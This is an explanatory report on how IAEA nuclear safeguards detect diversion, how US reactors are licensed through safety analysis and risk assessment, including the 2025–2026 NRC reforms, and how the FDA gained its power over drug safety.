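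The state must also describe the design of each facility, including its layout, its equipment and the route material takes through it. It provides preliminary information when it decides to build and further details before any nuclear material arrives. Inspectors compare the finished building with the drawings, and may repeat the check until they confirm that the facility is decommissioned. Without such checks, a state could remove plutonium solution from a tank through an undeclared pipe without the accounts showing it.

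The duty to admit inspectors has limits. On routine visits, inspectors may see only the records and agreed "strategic points" within the site. A facility with very small holdings, such as 5 kg of plutonium or less, receives at most one routine inspection a year. Critical slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) traces these limits to INFCIRC/153, which requires the IAEA to avoid "hampering" a state's economic and technological development and to protect commercial secrets. West Germany and Japan, which were building large nuclear industries at the time, pressed for such limits during the negotiations over the text.

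### Counting, sealing and swabbing

Inspectors first compare the plant's ledger with the reports its government sent to the IAEA. The agency also matches the shipments one state declares with the receipts another declares, much as the OPCW does for Schedule 2 chemicals.

At a reactor, most of the nuclear material is in fuel assemblies, which are bundles of metal-clad rods. Inspectors can count the assemblies, but a count would not expose a dummy, so they also use radiation detectors. Spent fuel in a cooling pond produces a faint blue glow, called Cherenkov light, which inspectors can observe from above the water. One newer instrument builds an image from gamma rays and can reveal a single missing rod.

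With seals and cameras, inspectors do not have to repeat every measurement. If they measure a container's contents in March, close it with a seal and find the seal intact in September, they can rely on the March result. Some seals have unique markings that are hard to copy. Others contain a battery-powered circuit that records each opening. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure the contents again, although the break does not prove theft, since a worker may have caused it by accident.

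Environmental sampling can detect activities that the accounts omit. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. If a plant declares that it enriches uranium to no more than 5%, a particle enriched to 30% needs an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, because second-hand equipment can carry particles from another country. Inspectors can also bring in particles, so the sampling team first swabs its own hands and clothes.

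Some of the IAEA's methods address particular ways of cheating. A state might lend plutonium from one plant to another so that inspectors count it twice, but the IAEA can inspect both plants at the same time. At fuel factories, it uses random inspections at short notice. The operator regularly submits production data to an electronic "mailbox" without knowing whether an inspector is about to arrive, so it cannot adjust the figures to suit the visit.

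In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### How much, how soon and how surely

No audit can trace every gram, so the IAEA plans its work around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further before it could make a weapon. For natural uranium, it is 10 tonnes.

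These figures allow for losses in manufacturing, but critics consider them too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that makers with little technical skill need about 6 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton weapon and highly skilled makers need about 3 kg. If so, skilled makers could build two bombs from the amount of plutonium that the IAEA counts as enough for one.

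The International Atomic Energy Agency sets its deadlines for detecting diversion by estimating how long a state would need to turn each form of nuclear material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time | Standard detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
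| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops and rehearsed with substitute metals, and they exclude transport and final assembly. Even so, for the most dangerous materials, a well-prepared state could finish the metal parts before the detection period ends. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of the one-month detection goal in July 2025, when verification of the country's highly enriched uranium was already overdue.

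Inspectors rarely measure everything, so they also have to decide how sure they want to be. The glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common detection probabilities for a sample. It gives 1% as an example of an acceptable probability of a false alarm, which means concluding that material is missing when none is. A missed diversion is a false pass, and a false alarm resembles a false refusal, although it leads first to an investigation rather than a plant closure.

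A hypothetical store shows how these probabilities determine the amount of work. Suppose that it contains 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. Anyone who wants 8 kg must empty at least four of them. The usual formula for the number of cans to test is

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

where *N* is the number of cans, *d* is the number that a thief would have to empty and *β* is the tolerated chance of missing them all. With *N* = 200 and *d* = 4, inspectors must test 88 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can, 32 for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance.

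A more careful thief could take 40 g from every can and replace it with something of the same weight. Inspectors would then need to open very few cans, because every one would be defective, but a quick radiation check might miss a 2% shortfall in plutonium. Inspectors therefore combine crude tests on many items with precise laboratory analysis of a few.

### When the books do not balance

Sampling works well when the material comes in countable units. Safeguards are harder to apply at "bulk-handling" plants, such as enrichment, reprocessing and fuel-fabrication plants, where plutonium or uranium moves through tanks and pipes as liquid, powder or gas. *Unsafeguardable* identifies these plants as the ones that strain the IAEA most.

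The basic check is an equation for material unaccounted for, usually shortened to MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For a store of sealed fuel assemblies, the recorded inventory minus the physical inventory should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. A plant that handles nuclear material in bulk will almost never get zero, even if everybody is honest, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some material sticks to the inside of pipes, filters and glove boxes. The result can even be negative, which means the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

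In the 1970s experts used operating experience to set values for the measurement error that a well-run plant should achieve. The standard deviation is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separately stored waste.

One per cent is a large amount of plutonium at a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. With one balance a year, the standard deviation of material unaccounted for (MUF) is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If nobody takes anything, the results will follow a bell curve centred on zero with that standard deviation.

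If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should investigate only when MUF exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. If the state removes 132 kg, measurement error will put the result below the alarm level half the time. The test has a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if the loss is at least twice as large, about 264 kg or 33 significant quantities.

The test can barely distinguish the loss of a single significant quantity from no loss at all. It would raise an alarm about 6% of the time if a plant were missing 8 kg, compared with 5% if nothing were missing. With a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, the smallest loss it can reliably detect rises to about 318 kg.

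### Closing the accounts more often

Operators can reduce the error in each balance by closing the accounts more often, because less plutonium passes through the plant between balances. The table uses the same 1% error and 8,000 kg plant, and assumes 50 working weeks a year.

| Balance | Plutonium processed | Standard deviation | Loss detected with 95% probability | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
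| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg | 33 |
| Quarterly | 2,000 kg | 20 kg | 66 kg | 8 |
| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg | 2.7 |
| Weekly | 160 kg | 1.6 kg | 5.3 kg | 0.7 |

On these figures, a weekly balance would meet the goal. Actual plants do worse because part of the error does not shrink as the period gets shorter. To close a balance without emptying the plant, the operator must estimate the amount of plutonium inside the running equipment. If that were 500 kg, known to within 1% at the start and end of the period, those two estimates alone would give a standard deviation of 7 kg. The reliably detectable loss would stay near 23 kg however short the period was.

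Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a plant with no diversion and independent weekly balances would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Inspectors can raise the alarm threshold, but then they miss more real losses.

A state could also take a little at a time. At 2 kg a month, it would have three significant quantities after a year, though each monthly loss would be less than a third of a standard deviation. If the monthly errors were independent, adding up the twelve balances would detect the diversion about a quarter of the time. If the errors all came from one badly calibrated instrument, they would not cancel out, and the chance of detection would fall to about 9%.

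In addition to using the equation, IAEA inspectors can cover the routes by which plutonium is likely to leave a plant with cameras, seals and radiation monitors. INFCIRC/153 allows inspectors to be present continuously at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Anyone diverting material must then defeat the monitoring as well as conceal the loss in the accounts. Defenders of safeguards can fairly reply that the 264 kg figure describes the weakness of one method, and that a government may be deterred by a risk of detection well below 95%.

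Seals and cameras are harder to assess than a material balance, because nobody can calculate the chance that a camera will record a diversion route the designers did not foresee. The glossary states that measuring the nuclear material is the ultimate way to resolve an anomaly in the seals or cameras. If a camera fails in a large reprocessing plant, inspectors must therefore fall back on material accounting, where the measurements may be uncertain by many kilograms.

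Innocent discrepancies can be large, as two Japanese plants have shown. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium had accumulated inside equipment at a fuel-fabrication plant in Tokai, and the operator needed about two years to recover most of it. In 2003, Japan disclosed a shortfall of 206 kg at the nearby reprocessing plant, built up over a quarter of a century. Officials later reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg, attributing most of the rest to waste and radioactive decay. Neither case produced evidence of diversion, but for years no one could have distinguished these losses from a theft using the accounts alone.

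The dispute over whether safeguards on bulk-handling plants are effective goes back at least to 1990, when Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised the question in an essay that *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls seminal. The later paper warns the IAEA against neglecting basic accounting at declared plants while it pursues broader reforms. A University of Texas group concluded in the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) that the agency could not confidently detect in time the removal of enough material for many bombs.

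The Texas group proposed stopping the spread of enrichment and reprocessing plants, which would replace permission based on proof with a prohibition where the test is too weak. The arithmetic supports that argument best for large plants that separate plutonium. It gives little reason to doubt safeguards at ordinary power reactors, where the fuel stays in countable assemblies and the timeliness goals are longer.

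### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq exposed a different weakness. It had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers under a UN Security Council resolution discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme during those earlier inspections.

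Part of the programme used calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes by bending beams of charged atoms with large magnets. The United States had used them for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few analysts expected to find them in Iraq. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq had also done secret work at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those that inspectors had been visiting. The routine rules had confined inspectors to the strategic points in the declared buildings.

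Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list several routes by which a state could get a bomb, and note that traditional safeguards were designed to detect only one, diversion from a declared plant. Iraq mainly used a different route, building covert facilities, so the inspectors' finding about its declared material was correct but falsely reassuring.

Iraq also planned to make a single weapon from its declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded research-reactor fuel. Inspectors found the fuel in place that November, and the war interrupted the project, which became known only in 1995. Inspections every few months would have given little protection if the scientists had started work just after a visit.

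The IAEA already had some legal power to look further. Its agreement with Iraq covered all nuclear material, declared or not. INFCIRC/153 also provides for special inspections of other locations if the state's information is inadequate, but the state must agree to the extra access. The agency had not used this power in Iraq. Like challenge inspections under the chemical treaty, special inspections had little effect unless someone was willing to request them.

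### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1993 the agency started Programme 93+2, a reform intended to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. Existing agreements allowed some of the measures, but others needed new legal authority. In 1997 the Board of Governors therefore approved the Model Additional Protocol, which each state may choose to accept.

The Additional Protocol extends a state's declarations beyond nuclear material to the industry around it. A state must report its uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites, certain wastes, and research on the fuel cycle even when the research uses no nuclear material. It must also report exports of listed equipment and materials, such as reactor-grade graphite and heavy water. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium, machinery and trained people, and each may leave a trace in these declarations.

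Inspectors also gain "complementary access" under the protocol. They can normally visit a declared nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can take environmental samples at other locations to resolve a question. Sampling across a wide area still needs the Board's approval, and a state may limit what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* describes the main innovation as greater authority to investigate undeclared activities.

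With both agreements in force, the IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. To draw this conclusion, the agency must find no sign of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The evidence for the last finding is that the agency searched and found nothing. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to detect undeclared material or activities if there were any, and nobody can measure that likelihood as they can measure the error of a set of scales.

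Analysts map the plausible technical routes by which a state could acquire one significant quantity. For example, a state with reactors but no reprocessing plant might divert spent fuel and reprocess it in a secret laboratory. Inspectors can then concentrate on detecting the steps in those routes. When a state has earned the broader conclusion, the agency may reduce some routine checks at its declared facilities. This rewards openness, but *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* raises the concern that ordinary accounting could be neglected.

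According to the IAEA, 144 states had Additional Protocols in force by 30 June 2025, 138 of them alongside comprehensive safeguards agreements. Another 47 states had safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. A government planning a secret nuclear programme would have a reason to remain without one, although many of these 47 states have little or no nuclear industry.

### The latest findings

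For 2025, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, the same number as for 2024. It was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Xinhua reported field verifications in 191 states in 2025, and the IAEA evaluator Kristine Madden said 192 states were under safeguards by July 2026 (Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*).

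In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

| States under safeguards in 2024 | Number | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
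| Comprehensive agreement, no Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated small quantities protocol | 15 | None |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Safeguarded items remained in peaceful activities |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as agreed |

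One of the 15 states with outdated protocols also had an Additional Protocol, which brings the number with both agreements to 137. Three more NPT members had no comprehensive agreement in force and received no conclusion.

The small quantities protocol dates from 1974 and simplifies safeguards for states with little or no nuclear material. The original text suspends the state's duty to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify anything there, so the IAEA now declines to draw a conclusion about states that still use it. The IAEA's Board approved a stricter version in 2005, but it applies only to states that accept it. Saudi Arabia, which plans to develop nuclear power, gave up its protocol altogether in 2024.

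A finding that no material was diverted may cover only part of a country's nuclear activities. India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, have placed only particular reactors, materials or equipment under safeguards, often as a condition of foreign supply. The agency can truthfully report that these items stayed in peaceful use while military plants elsewhere in the country operate without inspection.

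Missing evidence can also prevent the IAEA from drawing a conclusion about a cooperative state. For 2025, the agency again could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material. In its statement, the European Union attributed the problem to conditions outside Ukraine's control and added that the IAEA had found no sign of proliferation. For Iran, the agency could not draw any conclusion about the material previously declared at several sites.

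### What a clean finding leaves open

Even a perfect material balance does not reveal a state's intentions. When the IAEA maps a state's possible routes to a bomb, it judges whether they are technically plausible, not whether the government wants to follow them. A state may build an enrichment plant for cheaper fuel, for a future weapons option or for both, and the accounts will look the same. Some weapons research does not appear in the accounts at all, such as simulating an implosion on a computer, which requires no uranium.

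A state can also withdraw from the NPT. Article X allows this with three months' notice if the state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only while the state remains a party to the treaty. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, is the only state to have used the provision. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn a stock of pure plutonium oxide into weapon parts in one to three weeks, so a clean final inspection might provide little assurance after the state left.

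*Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient* treats enrichment and reprocessing plants as a danger even when every inspection goes well, because their owners are "within arm's reach" of a weapon. Safeguards can give other governments warning, but the warning is useful only if it arrives early enough for them to act.

The accounts also do not show whether a reactor is safe to operate. Japan had received the broader conclusion for several years when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011. The water disabled most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

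## How a reactor is licensed before any accident has tested it

Before a nuclear power station can be built and run, a national regulator must judge whether it is safe enough, including whether a wave could disable its generators. This licensing is a permit-with-proof regime, but the applicant cannot measure the harm in a trial as a drug company does. Suppose a company wants to show that its design melts down less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Even with no accidents, it would need about 30,000 reactor-years of operation to be 95% confident, equivalent to a hundred identical reactors running for three centuries. A meltdown during such a trial would also be ruinous. The Japanese government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen.

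The proof is therefore an argument. Engineers test what they can, such as pumps, valves and fuel rods, and calculate what would happen if those parts failed in combination.

### From application to operation

In the United States, the company argues to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that its reactor will be safe. Under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, it applies first for a construction permit, with a preliminary safety analysis report, and later for an operating licence, with a final report. Part 52 allows a single application for both. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 2026 proposal to revise the rules, the final report gives the methods of analysis, the job of each safety system and the reasons to believe the system can do that job. British companies similarly present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument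 that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Before licensing a reactor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public, and the applicant bears the burden of proof. In January 2022 the NRC rejected the company Oklo's application to build a small reactor in Idaho because the application left gaps in its account of possible accidents, not because the agency had found the reactor dangerous.

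Much of the report deals with design-basis accidents, which are imagined failures that the plant must survive. Nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a typical case is a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. The applicant must show that emergency cooling would keep the fuel's metal cladding below about 1,200°C. The analysis is deliberately pessimistic and assumes that outside power also fails, as does one component of the safety system (the "single failure criterion"). The applicant must also show that a person at the edge of the site would receive no more than 25 rem of radiation in the worst two hours, about 40 times an average American's yearly dose.

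Most of these answers come from computer models, which researchers check against experiments. From 1978 to 1985, researchers in Idaho deliberately let the cooling water escape from a reactor built for the purpose. This is the closest the industry has come to a trial, but the reactor was much smaller than the ones companies sell.

Because the list of imagined accidents may be incomplete, regulators also require defence in depth, meaning several separate protections against the same harm. Ceramic pellets hold most of the radioactive material, metal tubes enclose the pellets, a steel vessel encloses the tubes and a containment building encloses the vessel. Emergency plans cover the failure of all these barriers. Under the NRC's guidance, as Kadak (2008) summarises it in lecture notes, protection should be reasonably balanced between preventing core damage, preventing containment failure and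 limiting the consequences, and should not rely too heavily on procedures to make up for a weak design.

NRC staff review the application and may run their own calculations. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel created by federal law, gives the Commission a separate opinion. People the plant might affect can contest the application at a hearing.

Once the plant is running, the NRC stations inspectors there permanently. The licence limits how the operator may run the reactor and requires regular tests of safety equipment. These checks can miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than 15 cm of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold back the pressurised water. The previous autumn, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection,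 but the agency let it run until February.

### An event tree with two generators

Design-basis analysis shows whether a plant would survive a chosen set of accidents. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often worse accidents would occur. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the first full study of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. A review panel found that the study had understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) traces the accident's effect on probabilistic risk assessment up to 1995, when the NRC adopted a general policy on its use.

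An analyst begins with an initiating event and draws branches for whether each safety system works or fails. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years, a frequency of 0.05 a year. It has two diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the core is damaged. These numbers are invented, and a real plant would also have batteries, steam-driven pumps and a crew trying to restore power.

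If the generators fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Multiplying by 0.05 gives 0.00002 a year, or core damage once in 50,000 years.

If a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel or a flood, the chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The chance of two separate failures is 0.018 × 0.018 = 0.000324. The total chance of losing both generators is 0.002324, and core damage now comes once in about 8,600 years.

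| After the grid fails | Yearly frequency, independent failures | Yearly frequency, one failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A starts | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| A fails, B starts | 0.00098 | 0.00088 |
| Both fail, core damaged | 0.00002 | 0.00012 |

Common-cause failure makes the accident almost six times as frequent, although each generator is as reliable as before. Adding a third generator, the obvious remedy, would reduce core damage only from once in 8,600 years to about once in 10,000 if the shared cause disables all three. With independent failures, it would reduce core damage to once in 2.5 million years. Putting one generator on higher ground or buying one of a different type would be better.

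Some reactors have lost several safety systems to a single cause. In 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at Browns Ferry in Alabama set fire to cables that served several safety systems. The Fukushima tsunami was another shared cause, and it struck after the earthquake had cut the grid connection. One air-cooled generator in a higher building survived, and its power helped the crew save two of the six reactors.

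### The safety goals

The NRC's 1986 safety goals limit how much a nuclear plant may add to the risks people already face. As the NRC has restated the policy, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for an average person living nearby should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people in the wider area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. By the NRC's figures, these limits are about 5 deaths per 10 million people a year from reactor accidents and 20 per 10 million from cancer.

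Nobody can observe such small risks, so the NRC uses two substitutes that a risk assessment can calculate: core damage no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radioactive material, before people nearby can get away, no more than once in 100,000. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains how these substitutes are derived. For example, if a large early release gave each person nearby a 3% chance of prompt death, one release in 100,000 years would mean a yearly risk of 3 in 10 million, which is within the limit.

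A plant that misses these figures does not automatically lose its licence. In 2000 the Commission told its staff that safety goals are ["goals" and not limits](), and declined to make preventing severe core damage a separate safety goal.

The NRC commissioners also rejected a proposed statement that there be no adverse impact on the environment. The goals therefore give little weight to some of the worst effects of an accident. The Fukushima accident forced more than 150,000 people from their homes, but radiation caused no prompt deaths.

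### Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years

The world has about 415 operating reactors. If each had a core-damage accident once in 10,000 years on average, there would be one somewhere in the world about every 24 years.

The industry has accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years, in which the benchmark rate implies two accidents. Three well-known accidents have occurred, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Chance alone would produce three or more about 32% of the time at the benchmark rate, so the record is compatible with it, although the count depends on what qualifies as an accident.

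| What counts | Number | Reactor-years per event | Interval for 415 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a major core-damage accident | 3 | 6,700 | 16 years |
| Reactors that melted at those sites | 5 | 4,000 | 10 years |
| Sites with a large release | 2 | 10,000 | 24 years |

The three Fukushima meltdowns shared a cause, so counting them separately exaggerates how much evidence they provide. Leaving out smaller accidents, however, understates the rate. Adding the partial fuel melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 would double the rate for sites. The two large releases imply a rate above the guideline of one in 100,000, though evacuation at Fukushima began before the largest releases, so they may not count as "early".

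Published estimates differ for similar reasons. Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry (2012) divided 14,500 reactor-years by four meltdowns, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. They rounded the result, one meltdown per 3,625 reactor-years, to one per 5,000, and concluded that a major accident could be expected every 10 to 20 years. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette (2016) ranked more than 200 nuclear incidents by cost. They estimated that an accident as costly as Three Mile Island was more likely than not every 10 to 20 years, and one on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima once or twice a century.

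Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque (2014) objected to treating accidents as independent events with a constant rate, since safety changes over time. In their model, which gave more weight to recent years, Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a meltdown in the following year about tenfold. A simple average over the whole record would have risen much less.

Defenders of the industry argue that old accidents are weak evidence about present reactors. Chernobyl's design had dangerous physical characteristics and no Western-style containment, and operators elsewhere added equipment after each accident. This is a fair objection to projecting the past accident rate forward, but an analyst who excludes every accident whose cause engineers have since corrected will always be left with a record that shows no accidents.

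The evidence is harder to reconcile with the lower rates that many operators calculate. Japanese utilities, for example, report core-damage rates between one in 100,000 and one in a million reactor-years. If the worldwide average had always been one in 100,000, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 0.1%. The physicist Suvrat Raju (2016) likewise concluded from a Bayesian analysis that the record contradicts the industry's estimates. Today's plants may be much safer than the historical average, but they have not operated long enough to prove a rate that low.

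### Missing branches

An event tree includes only the accident sequences its analysts thought of. Fukushima's designers and operator had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that struck was about 14 metres high. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. Omitting a way to fail always lowers the calculated risk, although pessimistic assumptions elsewhere may offset this.

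Even the known branches leave room for judgement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compared reported risks at plants with nearly identical designs. The estimated likelihood that some events would lead to core damage was 10 to 20 times higher at Callaway in Missouri than at its twin, Wolf Creek in Kansas. Differences in location and management could explain part of this, but a gap that large suggests the analysts made different assumptions.

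Supporters of risk assessment reply that its main use is to rank weaknesses. In the two-generator example, the shared cause accounts for 86% of the estimated frequency of core damage. If the grid failed ten times as often as the analyst assumed, the estimate would be ten times too low, but the shared cause would still account for 86% of the total and be the first thing to fix.

The history of station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power, supports this reply. American risk studies had identified it as a leading danger at reactors similar to Fukushima's, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to show that they could cope with it for a time. A blackout destroyed the Fukushima reactors. Analysts had ranked this weakness highly without foreseeing the tsunami that exposed it. However, a ranking does not help with a hazard that the analysis omits, and it is not enough for a licensing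 decision that depends on the total risk estimate.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Donald Trump in effect accused the NRC of refusing too many reactors that it should have licensed. According to the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the agency had guarded against remote risks without regard to the cost, and only two reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Regulation only partly explains this, since utilities also cancelled many orders as demand growth slowed and construction costs rose.

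The order required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, to weigh the benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to focus on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC can still meet the deadline by refusing an applicant that has not proved its case, though it is less certain that hurried reviewers will do so.

The NRC had been preparing Part 53, its new rule for advanced reactors, for years before the order. The rule took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, and companies may still choose the older routes. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), it keeps the 25-rem limit for design-basis accidents and uses risk measures and defence in depth for other events. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) points out in *Navigating Nuclear* that risk assessment mostly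 supplements the older rules but is central to the new one. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* argues that the rule therefore lacks a single definition of "safe enough". An applicant has to defend its safety standard as well as its reactor, and the NRC might accept different standards from different applicants.

Part 53 also drops the single failure criterion. The NRC's *Part 53* explains that the criterion ignored how much a component matters to safety, and that risk evaluation, defence in depth and monitoring can serve its purpose better. That may be true where analysts have good failure data, but they have little for a new design. The two-generator example shows how much a risk evaluation can depend on one assumption about shared causes of failure.

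A further proposal would change which accidents applicants under the older rules must study. The NRC would sort events by how often they are likely to begin and require a less demanding analysis of the rarer ones. The agency acknowledges that some events could be left out altogether as "non-credible", unless a specific regulation covers them, as one does for station blackout. An analyst could underestimate the frequency of a rare natural hazard, as happened with the Fukushima tsunami, and so exclude it from the analysis that might have revealed its consequences.

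In October 2026 the NRC completed a rule that lets applicants use results from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has tested. The order had called for the NRC to review only the new risks of commercial use. Under the final rule, applicants must still show that they comply with NRC requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A test reactor can provide good evidence about how a design behaves, but a few years of operation cannot establish how often rare accidents happen.

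Licensing hearings will now begin before NRC staff finish their technical review, and most should end within about a year. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) notes that the standards for a licence stay the same. In November the NRC also narrowed the advisory committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports. This saves time on familiar designs, but somebody must recognise in advance which issues are significant.

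The clearest proposed change in the burden of proof concerns routine radiation. Operators must now keep doses below fixed limits and "as low as reasonably achievable". *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC proposes to drop the second duty but keep the limits, with stricter precautions as workers' doses approach them. The existing duty rests on a model in which every dose carries some risk. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that at low doses, researchers struggle to separate cancers caused by radiation from the rest. The present rule places the burden of that uncertainty on operators, who must reduce even small doses where reasonable. Under the proposal, doses well below the limits would need less justification.

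The accident record will not soon show whether these changes have made American reactors less safe. If the core-damage rate at the country's roughly 94 reactors tripled from the benchmark of one in 10,000 reactor-years, there would still be a 75% chance of a decade without core damage at any of them.

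## How drug trials establish safety and what they miss

Unlike a reactor builder, a drug company can try the actual product on a few people and stop if the results are bad, although trials still miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. American companies have had to supply evidence of safety only since 1938, and two disasters led to the present rules.

### How the FDA gained its veto

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. The company checked the mixture's flavour, smell and appearance but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, about a third of them children. FDA inspectors tracked down most of the supply, but the agency had no power to seize a drug for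 being poisonous, so it relied on a labelling offence. The company had called the product an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But a company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days, or 180 if it asked for an extension, so a drug could reach the market simply because the regulator was slow or overworked.

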